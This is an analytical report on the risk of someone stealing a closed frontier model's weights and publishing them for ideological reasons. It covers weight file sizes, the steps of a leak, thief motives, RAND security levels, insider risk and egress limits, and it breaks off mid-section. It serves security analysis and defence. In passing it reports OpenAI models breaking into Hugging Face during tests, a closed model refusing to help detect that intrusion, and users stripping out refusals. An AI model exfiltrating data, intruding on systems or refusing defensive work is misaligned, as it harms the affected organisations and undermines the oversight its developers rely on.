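# Stealing and publishing frontier AI model weights for ideological reasons

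## Model weights and the steps between a company's servers and a public torrent

An ideological weight leak is the theft of a closed AI model's weights by someone who intends to publish them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. A closed model's weights stay on servers its developer controls. Writers on weight theft mostly worry about a foreign government or rival company using the model in secret, but a release-motivated thief wants everyone to have it. They might believe that no company should own a powerful technology alone, or want outsiders to be able to inspect a system its developer keeps hidden. As of early December 2026, no confirmed case involving a closed frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability of its time) was publicly known, so any assessment of the risk has to rely on other kinds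 of evidence.

### Weights as files

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, by doing a very long calculation. Software turns the text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with billions of stored numbers called parameters, or weights. The weights are random at the start of training. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights encode the model's abilities.

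RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, focused its 2024 study of AI security on model weights because the computing power, data and research behind a model all end up in them. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but a copy of a model's weights costs about as much as the disk that holds it.

Training a model takes weeks or months on machines that sometimes fail, so the developer regularly saves the weights to files and can resume from the last good copy. After training, every server that answers users loads the same weights from storage into memory. The weights are usually split across many numbered files, which can be copied like any others.

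Their size follows from one multiplication:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

One trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte (TB), or a thousand gigabytes (GB). The number of bytes per parameter depends on how precisely the developer stores each number. A 16-bit format takes two bytes, an 8-bit format one, and a 4-bit format half a byte. Less precise formats round the numbers more, which can reduce accuracy, though a developer can train the model to tolerate the rounding. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, reports this kind of training for 4-bit weights.

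Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, make it possible to check the arithmetic. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026), and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists its size in three formats. The programmer Simon Willison notes the sizes of new releases on his blog. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, he thought that Moonshot's Kimi K2 might be the largest open-weight release up to then (Willison, 2025). A year later he wrote about its successor in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), and soon afterwards about a model from another Chinese developer in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026). The last column of the table is the file size divided by the parameter count.

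| Model | Parameters | File size | Bytes per parameter | Source for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 958.52 GB | 0.96 | Willison |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 0.56 | Willison |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (August 2026) | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 0.53 | Willison |
| Ergo, 4-bit (December 2026) | 1.1 trillion | 626 GB | 0.57 | eTeknix |
| Ergo, 8-bit | 1.1 trillion | 1.17 TB | 1.06 | eTeknix |
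| Ergo, 16-bit | 1.1 trillion | 2.22 TB | 2.02 | eTeknix |

Most of the files are somewhat larger than the round figures because the compact formats store extra scaling numbers and developers tend to keep a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The French developer Mistral describes Mistral Large 4 as a one-trillion-parameter model, so the same arithmetic gives about 1 TB at one byte per parameter and 2 TB at two.

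RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially and counted their size as a help to the defender, since a very large file is easier to watch and harder to move. Open-weight models have gained parameters, but their file sizes have not grown in proportion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times the parameters of Kimi K2 in a file only about 1.6 times as large, and the DeepSeek model has 1.7 times K2's parameters in a smaller file. A defender who relies on file size therefore has to plan for the smallest version on the company's servers, which in Ergo's case is little more than a quarter the size of the largest.

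It is uncertain how far these figures apply to closed models, because their developers rarely disclose parameter counts. RAND's statement that GPT-4 takes up terabytes, for example, rests on an estimate from a podcast interview. Test scores are not a reliable guide to size either. On Amazon's own held-out software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100, against 85.3 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra, but a better score may come from better training as easily as from more parameters. Between half a terabyte and a few terabytes is a reasonable working figure, though it could be wrong for any particular model.

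### Open and closed models

Someone who uses a closed model sends requests over the internet and gets answers back, while the weights stay with the developer, who can watch for misuse and cut people off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. With an open-weight model, users run the weights on hardware they choose, and the developer may never learn what they do with them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Users can also alter the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests, producing what people in the field call an uncensored or "abliterated" model.

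In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Both sides were discussing developers who publish their own weights. Someone who steals weights to release them may use the same arguments for openness, but those arguments do not give anyone except the developer the right to decide.

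A release also differs from a leak in practice, because the developer controls when the weights become public. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights. The company also used those weeks for further training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is debatable how much such preparation protects anyone, given how readily users remove refusals. But a developer that finds something alarming during testing can hold the weights back, which it can no longer do after a theft.

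### Where the weights sit

A model's weights are first stored on the training cluster, the linked machines on which the developer trains it. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic) in its own European data centres. Once the model is finished, copies of the weights go to inference servers, the machines that run the model for users. One copy is often too large for a single chip's memory and has to be split across several, and a popular service runs many copies at once.

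A company can train a model on one kind of hardware and serve it on another. Amazon did Ergo's main training on GPU clusters and its later training on a mix of chips, and it serves the model on chips of its own design. Companies therefore routinely copy weights internally, and defenders have to distinguish permitted copying from theft.

Weights may also be stored in facilities that another company runs, since many developers rent data centres and some also sell access to their models through a cloud company's platform. The arrangement between the two companies then determines how many people at each can read the files.

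RAND observes that commercial models need high availability online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Weights on a disk in a vault with no network connection would be very well guarded, but the company couldn't use them to serve customers. Answering a user requires a server to compute with the weights, but it doesn't require any person to be able to copy them. RAND judges that most uses can go through interfaces that resist copying, so it considers weights easier to protect than a model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know and could carry out in their heads.

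### What a torrent is

A torrent is a file that its downloaders share directly with one another. Software divides the file into many small pieces and computes a short digital fingerprint for each. A newcomer needs only a small index of those fingerprints, or a link that leads to it, to find other participants and check that every piece arrives intact. Each participant uploads the pieces they have while downloading the rest. Someone who has a full copy and keeps uploading it is called a seeder.

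The first seeder has to upload roughly one complete copy. After that, the others can supply each other, and the file stays available even if the first seeder disconnects for good. This is the main difference from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish most open-weight models. There, one company stores the files and can delete them.

### The four steps

Between a closed model and a world in which strangers run it lie four steps:

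1. Reaching the weights: the thief gets to a position from which they can read the files, by breaking in from outside or by already working there.
2. Moving them out: the thief gets a usable copy out of the company's network. The technical word is exfiltration.
3. Publishing them: the thief makes the copy available to anyone, for instance as a torrent.
4. Others running them: people with suitable hardware download the weights and put them to use.

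Since each step depends on the one before, the chance of the whole is a product:

P(others run the stolen model) = P(reach) × P(move out, given reach) × P(publish, given moved out) × P(others run, given published)

Halving the chance of success at any one step halves the overall chance. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of reaching the weights and then a 20% chance of moving them out. The chance of completing both steps is 2%. The last two steps can only lower that figure, and they barely lower it if both are close to certain to succeed.

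A defender controls the first two steps. The company decides who can read the weights, through what interface, and how much data may leave the protected network in a given time (the egress limit). Security standards such as RAND's five security levels address these decisions. The two steps need separate attention because an employee who works with the weights every day has a chance at or near 100% of completing the first, so the company's protection against that employee depends on the second.

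The company has very little control over the third step. It can ask a hosting site to take files down, and it can sue a thief it manages to identify, but neither measure stops a torrent's individual participants from sharing the files.

The developer cannot control the fourth step either, but there are still obstacles. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the minimum hardware for Ergo as four of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for the 4-bit version, eight Blackwell GPUs for the 8-bit version and 16 GPUs for the full 16-bit version. These requirements exclude nearly every household but very few technology companies. A stolen model may also arrive without its code. RAND says that, besides computing power, an attacker needs only the architecture to run the weights, and might be able to infer it from their structure. With an official open-weight release, the developer normally supplies what users need to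 run the model, so running stolen weights alone would be somewhat harder than people's experience with Ergo or Kimi K3 suggests.

### Evidence in the absence of a case

No case has been confirmed of someone carrying out all four steps with a closed frontier model for ideological reasons. It is fairly likely that none has occurred, because someone who steals weights in order to publish them succeeds only if people notice. The lack of a confirmed case would be weaker evidence against espionage, since a spy who copies a model has every reason to stay quiet and the victim may never find out. It also doesn't rule out failed attempts, which companies need not announce, or future thefts.

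In place of direct evidence, we have to rely on six kinds of indirect evidence. Argument can establish what a thief would need, for example that publishing the weights takes no computing power, but it can't show how often anyone will try. Expert assessment can also estimate how feasible a theft would be. RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, senior security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats, and had experts score how feasible each route to the weights would be for attackers of different strength. The scores are rough averages, most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND reports occasional significant disagreement. They are informed estimates of what attackers could do, but they don't cover what attackers want.

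Dividing the size of the weights file by an egress limit gives the number of days needed to copy it out, provided the limit holds in practice. Researchers can run experiments to test whether a defence or a tracing method works, but a real intruder may not keep to the conditions they set up. Case reports describe real events. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and the clear case is Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Such reports cover only what became public, and the models were not necessarily guarded the way a closed frontier model is today.

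Observation of released models is the most plentiful of the six kinds of evidence. Once an open-weight model is online, the world is in much the same position as after a successful theft and publication, and anyone can watch how fast copies spread and what people do to them. The third and fourth steps are therefore comparatively easy to study without a theft. But we learn almost nothing this way about the first two steps, where defenders have control. Much of the evidence on those steps is expert judgement about systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

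## Why a thief who wants to publish needs no computing power

A thief who wants to use a stolen model needs accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), and one who wants to make money from it also needs someone who will pay. A thief who wants to publish the weights only has to pass the files on, so several obstacles that make stolen weights less attractive to other thieves don't apply.

### What different thieves need after the theft

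Most accounts of who might steal weights sort attackers by how well they can break in. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study, describes five classes. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the strongest is a state with thousands of people and perhaps $1 billion. The third class includes large cybercrime groups and hacker collectives such as Anonymous, as well as employees who decide to steal, because many of the same defences work against both outsiders and employees. Nevo thinks the weaker attackers mostly want money or fun.

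The table below sorts thieves by purpose because their skill at breaking in is a poor guide to what they need after the theft. It is based on reasoning about their aims, since there are hardly any cases to check it against.

| Thief | Accelerators | Customers | Secrecy | Continued access to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State using the model itself | Many, for heavy use | None | High: exposure has a diplomatic cost | Valuable, because models go out of date |
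| Competitor | Many, though it may own them already | Yes, for its products | High: the developer could sue | Valuable, for the same reason |
| Criminal | Only to run the model or sell access to it | One buyer for the files, or many users | Until the buyer pays, and about their identity afterwards | Useful for a second theft |
| Release-motivated thief | None | None | About their identity, and about the theft until others hold copies | None |

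A state has the most to gain from running the model in private. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the greatest danger to the United States is the theft of internal models, which China could use to strengthen its military. Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives a second reason. He imagines a lagging country stealing an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster and using it in its own laboratories. At least one company has a model of roughly this kind. Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But a country that stole such a model would benefit only by running it, which would take a great many accelerators.

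A criminal can avoid those costs by selling the weights. Banerjee supposes that a government might pay $100 million or more, though he doubts the weights are worth that much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He also assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy them. A criminal could instead demand money from the developer for not publishing the weights, but would have to keep them private until the developer paid.

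A thief who wants to publish the weights also needs secrecy, but for a shorter time. They probably want to hide who they are, and they fail if someone stops them before other people have the files. After that, the theft is meant to be public. Banerjee thinks nation-states are unlikely to publish, because it would hurt them diplomatically if the world learned that they had stolen an American frontier model. He also points out that a company that discovers a theft will tighten its security. The thief may therefore get only one chance, which is enough to publish one model, although Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances, "because security is hard".

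### Why selling access to a stolen model is hard

Banerjee says he wrote his post in little more than an hour, so it is better treated as an argument to check than as research. His argument about selling access holds up fairly well. A thief who offers a stolen model as an online service has to compete with its developer, which already sells the same thing, has more accelerators, and spreads their cost over far more users. Banerjee thinks Russia, for example, could not match OpenAI's prices even if it had OpenAI's weights.

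Banerjee allows that a thief's service could attract customers in one case, if the developer had never released the model and it offered better value than anything on sale. He expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model and winning them back, though he wonders in a footnote whether corporate bureaucracy would delay the release.

That reply holds only if the developer is willing to release the model. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, and some companies may now have models they consider too dangerous to offer to anyone, so the exception could be wider than Banerjee allows. But a thief who wanted to exploit it would still have to obtain the accelerators.

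A public service would also expose the thief. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a specific response only when a user types a secret phrase. The developer could then type the phrase into a suspicious service and check for that response.

These are good reasons to expect few thieves to start a business with stolen weights, but they don't apply to a thief who gives the weights away. The developer has no price to undercut and no customers to win back. If it recognises its own model, the thief loses at most some time, and may even welcome the recognition because it confirms to others that the files are genuine.

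### The argument in steps

The claim that publication takes no computing power can be set out as follows:

1. A release-motivated thief succeeds when enough other people hold complete copies of the weights.
2. Holding and passing on a copy takes storage and an internet connection, but no accelerators.
3. So the thief can succeed without ever running the model.
4. Anyone who later wants to run it has to pay for the accelerators themselves.
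5. So a shortage of accelerators, or of money to rent them, does not stop the thief from succeeding.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, because weights are files like any others. Uploading terabytes takes time and bandwidth, but not much computing power. Step 1 is more questionable, because some people who want a model to be free want others to use it, not just store copies of it. Such a thief's success depends on other people's computing power. The thief still doesn't have to pay for it, so a weaker version of the conclusion holds. The thief can publish the weights without accelerators, but can't ensure that anyone will run the model.

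Export controls on chips are the clearest example of a barrier that matters less when a thief's aim is publication. Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations restricted sales of AI chips to China and other countries of concern. Those limits would constrain a Chinese agency that stole a frontier model and tried to run it for thousands of analysts or researchers. A thief who only publishes the weights doesn't need to buy chips, so the controls don't hinder publication. They still limit what people in the restricted countries can do with the weights after downloading them.

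Controls on the weights themselves have a different weakness, because a person who has decided to steal the weights is already willing to break the law. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a framework with a new export category for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes how the framework exempted most weights, and argues that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication. An export rule like this could still add to the charges against a thief.

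Whether stolen weights lose value as newer models overtake them also depends on the thief's purpose. When Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo about this, he said that they lose value to a competitor within months, but that someone who could cause serious harm with a model can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one. Publication is similar, because the weights stay public after a newer model comes out.

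Banerjee calls the case of an ideological thief "very unlikely". He can imagine it if AI tools gave weak hackers enough help to break into the leading laboratories, but even then he would worry more about nation-states. But he seems to have outside hackers in mind, and an employee who already works with the weights needs much less help. A leak would also give nation-states the model, since even a government that would never have risked the theft could download it.

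### What it costs the people who run it

RAND put the cost of running a large model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which Nevo calls negligible compared with the cost of training. That comparison is fair for a large operator, but the price of a suitable server is a better guide to the cost for someone who downloads a leaked model and wants to try it.

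Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, and a server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. Each accelerator has 141 GB of memory:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

1,128 GB − 1,000 GB of weights = 128 GB left for use

The model fits, with about 11% of the memory to spare. While the model answers, software uses that spare memory to store intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far, so longer conversations and additional users take up more of it. A few people could share the server comfortably, and how many more could depends on the model's design.

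AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a server of this kind at $47.76 an hour in August 2026, in cities from London to São Paulo. Customers reserve these servers for at least a day and pay in advance, so the smallest purchase would be:

24 hours × $47.76 = $1,146

Thirty days would come to about $34,400. Other prices are of the same order. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed eight H200s at $50.44 an hour in December 2025. In Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)*, a smaller provider advertised single H200s at $4.59 an hour, or $36.72 for eight. Vantage's *p5en.48xlarge* lists a newer Amazon server with the same accelerators at $63.30 an hour on demand, or $24.90 for spare capacity that Amazon can take back.

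A thousand dollars a day is within reach of a small company, a university group or a few dozen enthusiasts who split the bill. It is also a poor deal for any one of them. The cost of each answer depends on how busy the server is:

cost per 1,000 tokens = hourly rent ÷ thousands of tokens generated per hour

At $47.76 an hour, the server would have to generate about 9.6 million tokens an hour, or some 2,650 a second, to match RAND's cost of half a cent per thousand tokens. One person using it alone and receiving 50 tokens a second without a break would get 180,000 tokens an hour at about 27 cents per thousand, which is 53 times as much. Banerjee's commercial thief fails because of this economy of scale. If the thief publishes the weights instead, the downloaders face the problem, and with only 128 GB of free memory they might struggle to serve enough people at once to bring the cost down that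 far.

The number of servers needed depends on the size of the model. The 4-bit version of Ergo, at 626 GB, would leave half a terabyte free on the same server, but the 8-bit version, at 1.17 TB, wouldn't fit. Kimi K3 would need two servers, at $95.52 an hour.

Finding a server may be harder than paying for one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster in spring 2026 to trying to buy drugs, and Jarvislabs warns that "available" on a pricing page often means a waiting list. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that Amazon raised the hourly price of this server from $34.61 to $39.80 in January 2026. By August the price was 38% higher than at the start of the year. Such scarcity would reduce how many people run a leaked model in its first weeks, but not how many download it, and they can wait for prices to fall.

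These figures should discourage a thief who wants to take power away from large companies. Those who already own accelerators, including rival companies and governments, would be best placed to use a leaked frontier model. Most of the public would have no right to the model and could make very little practical use of it unless somebody with hardware sold them access.

### Missing code, doubtful files and unwilling hosts

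Open-weight models reach ordinary users largely because companies compete to run them cheaply. This probably wouldn't happen with stolen weights. A reputable cloud company that knowingly offered them would risk a lawsuit from the developer, and many such companies do business with the same developers. Without reputable cloud companies, users would depend on private servers, or on operators who accept the legal risk and may be less trustworthy in other ways. So running a stolen model would probably stay more expensive for each user than running an official release of the same size.

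The files might also arrive without the model's architecture, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights. Nevo told Rodriguez that this doesn't always work completely, though he still considered the architecture and the necessary expertise "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. Banerjee adds that someone who can steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's other technical secrets too. If they haven't, and the design is unusual, skilled people may need some time to work it out, and we have no good basis for saying how long. But only one group has to succeed and share its code, and the thief need not belong to it.

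Some people would question whether the files are genuine, since anyone can present a terabyte of random numbers or a relabeled open-weight model as the stolen one. If the developer already sells access to the model, people who get the files running can put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers. The comparison is imprecise, because answers contain some randomness and a commercial service may add hidden instructions, but it would quickly expose a crude fake. An unreleased model is harder to verify because outsiders have nothing to compare it with and would have to judge it by its abilities alone.

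The developer can check at once whether the files are genuine, for instance with a secret phrase of the kind Banerjee describes. It may prefer not to share the result, but its reaction could still reveal the answer. When a customer's employee anonymously uploaded Miqu, a model from Mistral, to Hugging Face in 2024, Mistral's chief executive acknowledged the leak. A developer's demand to remove the files would also suggest that they were genuine.

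Most developers would react less cheerfully to a leak, and a hosting site that received a demand to remove the weights would probably comply. The thief would then lose a convenient, trusted place to publish, and some people won't download a file of unknown origin from anywhere else. But the thief could still use a torrent, which has no central host to refuse the file. All three difficulties can delay or limit the use of published weights, though none requires the thief to have an accelerator.

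### Motives for and against publication

That publication is cheap doesn't mean that anyone wants to do it. "Ideology" covers several beliefs, and they don't all point the same way.

Recent events give people who believe that knowledge should belong to everyone something to object to. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills also describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Someone who already resents private control of a powerful technology would resent that arrangement more.

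A thief might also want to punish a company. The employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Publication would hurt a company that earns its money from exclusive access to its models. It's unclear how much, because the weights would be expensive to run and reputable hosts would be reluctant to offer them. But the thief would only have to believe that the damage was worth it.

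The same article contains the best evidence of a motive against publishing. According to its more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe that their companies' most powerful models can be released safely, and some want the companies to stop training new models altogether. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous for its developer to offer under supervision may be angry enough to act, but has even more reason not to publish the weights, which would let strangers use the model without any supervision.

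Mills's sources are unnamed and weren't chosen as a representative sample, so we can't tell from them what share of employees feels this way. An employee who fears the model might also still want to expose it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and a worried employee might agree and conclude that outsiders need to see what the company has. Usually, though, the employee could show them with test results and internal documents, without releasing the weights. Workers also have lawful ways to object. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that some experts had resigned in protest or gone public with their concerns.

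The people most likely to favour publication have a strong belief in openness or a strong grievance, and think the danger is low. They may also tell themselves that a leak only brings forward what is coming anyway. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it could help hackers, and expected other companies to release models of similar ability within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If a model can find many flaws like that, the people who maintain the software need those months to repair them before everyone has the model.

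None of this should cast suspicion on people who argue for open weights. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance in July 2026 to build open-source AI tools for defence against cyberattacks. Their case was practical, since OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face during internal tests. Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed one refused to assist. OpenAI also signed that month's letter against a ban on open weights, although it keeps its most capable models closed and would be an obvious target for a thief who wants to publish. Amodei opposes a ban too, but he wants governments to test every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, and a thief would skip that step.

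## What security standards and companies say about access and outbound data

A thief who only wants to publish the weights doesn't need accelerators or customers, so the main remaining obstacles are the developer's own defences. Most public knowledge about these defences comes from RAND's 2024 study and a draft standard that builds on it, and the rest comes from developers' descriptions of their own security.

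### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

RAND listed 38 methods, in nine categories, that could help someone steal weights. They range from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee to seizing a data centre with soldiers. RAND included a method if it found a real case of its use against some digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. The list is therefore good evidence that these methods work against computers in general, but real cases of attacks designed for AI systems were still scarce.

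The experts' feasibility scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each one estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection, a description that does not fit a frontier developer. A method counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if they never get a copy. Each score describes the most capable member of a class of attackers. The third class includes both employees and criminal groups, so a high score there may reflect only what a criminal group can do.

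These scores are more useful for deciding which defences matter against which attackers, which is how RAND used them, because nobody can turn them into a probability that someone steals a frontier model. Eight of the 38 methods looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. Hackers, criminals or insiders might manage up to 30 others, many of which are cheaper than even some security specialists realise. The experts also agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states. Most thieves who want to release a model would probably belong to the weaker classes, so the study is more reliable about them, although the experts could still be wrong where they agree.

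The scores and further rounds of consultation led to five security levels, each with a list of suggested measures. For each level, the table gives one measure that applies directly to the weights. An "independent" layer of defence is one that should hold even if every other layer fails.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure for the weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
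| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of who opened the files | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Even authorised users can't simply read the files | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits all outbound data | 4 |
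| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights | 8 |

A hacktivist group, or an employee acting for a cause, would normally fall under SL3. RAND's list for SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5, but a company wouldn't need SL5 to stop a single disgruntled engineer.

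Stopping the engineer might require more than SL3 if the engineer has help. RAND points out that a spy who recruits an employee can pretend to be anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks the company should be more transparent, for example, would be told that the plan serves transparency. The employee would then believe they were leaking for a cause while a state supplied the skill and the money. The state might never publish the files, despite what it led the employee to believe.

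### Who and what can read the weights

Model weights are harder to guard because there is more than one copy. RAND considers five settings in which a company may have to protect them: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation. The number of copies tends to grow fastest in the public service, which uses many inference servers. There may also be copies that nobody planned to keep, such as old saves from training or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete. A thief who finds one of these doesn't have to defeat the protection around the official copy.

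A simple formula shows why the number matters. If each of *n* copies has the same independent chance *p* of leaking in a year, then:

P(at least one leaks) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, one hundred copies give a chance of about 9.5% that at least one will be. This exaggerates the risk from identical servers, because they share the same software and settings. A flaw tends to expose all of them or none, so the hundredth server adds little risk. The formula fits stray copies better, since they sit in different places with different weaknesses. That is a good reason for a company to search for unauthorised copies, as SL2 requires, and to keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, as SL3 requires.

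RAND also suggests limiting how many people can access the weights. For SL3, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights and get a limited amount of data back, at most 50 should be able to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. The experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

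Part of this disagreement goes away if "access" no longer means being able to read the files. A researcher can send code to a server that returns only a small amount of data, and someone who needs complete freedom can work in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. But RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give full access. Replacing them takes researchers time, so some companies may not have done it.

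#### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, nobody can copy the weights or change the code that protects them until a second authorised person agrees. This stops a lone employee, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. It fails if there is a way around it, such as the emergency override in many systems that lets one person act alone. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of, for example, 24 hours before a change to the protective code takes effect. Otherwise an intruder who controlled several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. Two-person approval doesn't help if both people want the theft to happen, or if the second approves requests without reading them.

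#### Hardware-protected memory

A company can encrypt weights on a disk, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them before computing with them. Anyone who controls the server at that moment, such as an administrator, a cloud company's technician or an intruder, may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip keeps the decryption key in a protected area and runs only code that the company has approved, and that code can output the model's answers but not its weights. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips.

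*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained in hardware protections for AI in 2026. The document is an early draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the draft, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, so the AI chip can't protect itself if that processor fails to. Commercial designs also don't try to withstand physical attacks. Approving each piece of code separately isn't enough, because operations that are harmless on their own might leak data in combination. Chip makers need years to add features that would close these gaps, so the draft tells companies to start talking to them early.

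#### Isolation

A network with no outside connection shuts out intruders who work only from a distance, but isolation is hard to maintain. One of RAND's experts said that classified government networks of this kind had unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. That is one person's figure, but the operators of these networks take isolation very seriously and test for it automatically. Isolation also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a company can't fully isolate the servers that handle public requests.

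### Employees who start on the inside

The company has already let employees who work with the weights past many of these measures. The experts disagreed about a lot, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The remaining barriers to theft depend on the employee's job. An engineer who can only send code to a protected server has to get the weights out through an interface that returns very little data. Egress limits may not stop the 20 or so people who can make copies, because a company sometimes has a legitimate reason to copy the full weights, such as setting up a new data centre, and its limits need an exception for that. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy. These other approvers are the most important defence against theft by someone who can make copies.

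The remaining measures aim to identify or deter potential thieves. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access. It also recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on people convicted of taking data from their employers, which found that in almost 40% of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That supports training staff to report concerns, but in most cases nobody is known to have noticed anything, and the report covers only people who were caught.

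In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues go further and sort staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. At least one person from the top level must also help approve any operation on the weights. They call this the strongest approximation of a government clearance that a private company can feasibly manage, and leave open whether it is enough without the government's help.

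Some of these measures may work less well against an ideological thief than against a greedy one. RAND suggests making sure employees know that the company will prosecute aggressively, but this is less likely to deter someone who expects and accepts punishment. Two-person approval also relies on accomplices being hard to find. Bribing a colleague is risky because they may report the offer, but a colleague who shares the thief's beliefs might be easier to approach, particularly in a company where many people are unhappy about the same thing. The US government guidance that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating the people who approve requests, which makes it harder for a thief to count on a sympathetic one. I know of no data on how much any of this matters for AI companies.

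Monitoring can also create problems. The same guidance recommends using personnel records to spot conflicts and disgruntled behaviour, but warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns and says lawyers should be involved. Managers at an AI company may also treat employees who object to its decisions as potential thieves. Most of these employees will never steal anything, and punishing open disagreement may push people towards secrecy.

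### Limiting what can leave

An egress limit is useful if the defences described so far fail, because a thief who has reached the weights still has to move hundreds of gigabytes or more through whatever connection the company has left open. RAND suggests a limit at each of its three higher security levels. The last column shows what each limit would allow for a model whose weights fill one terabyte.

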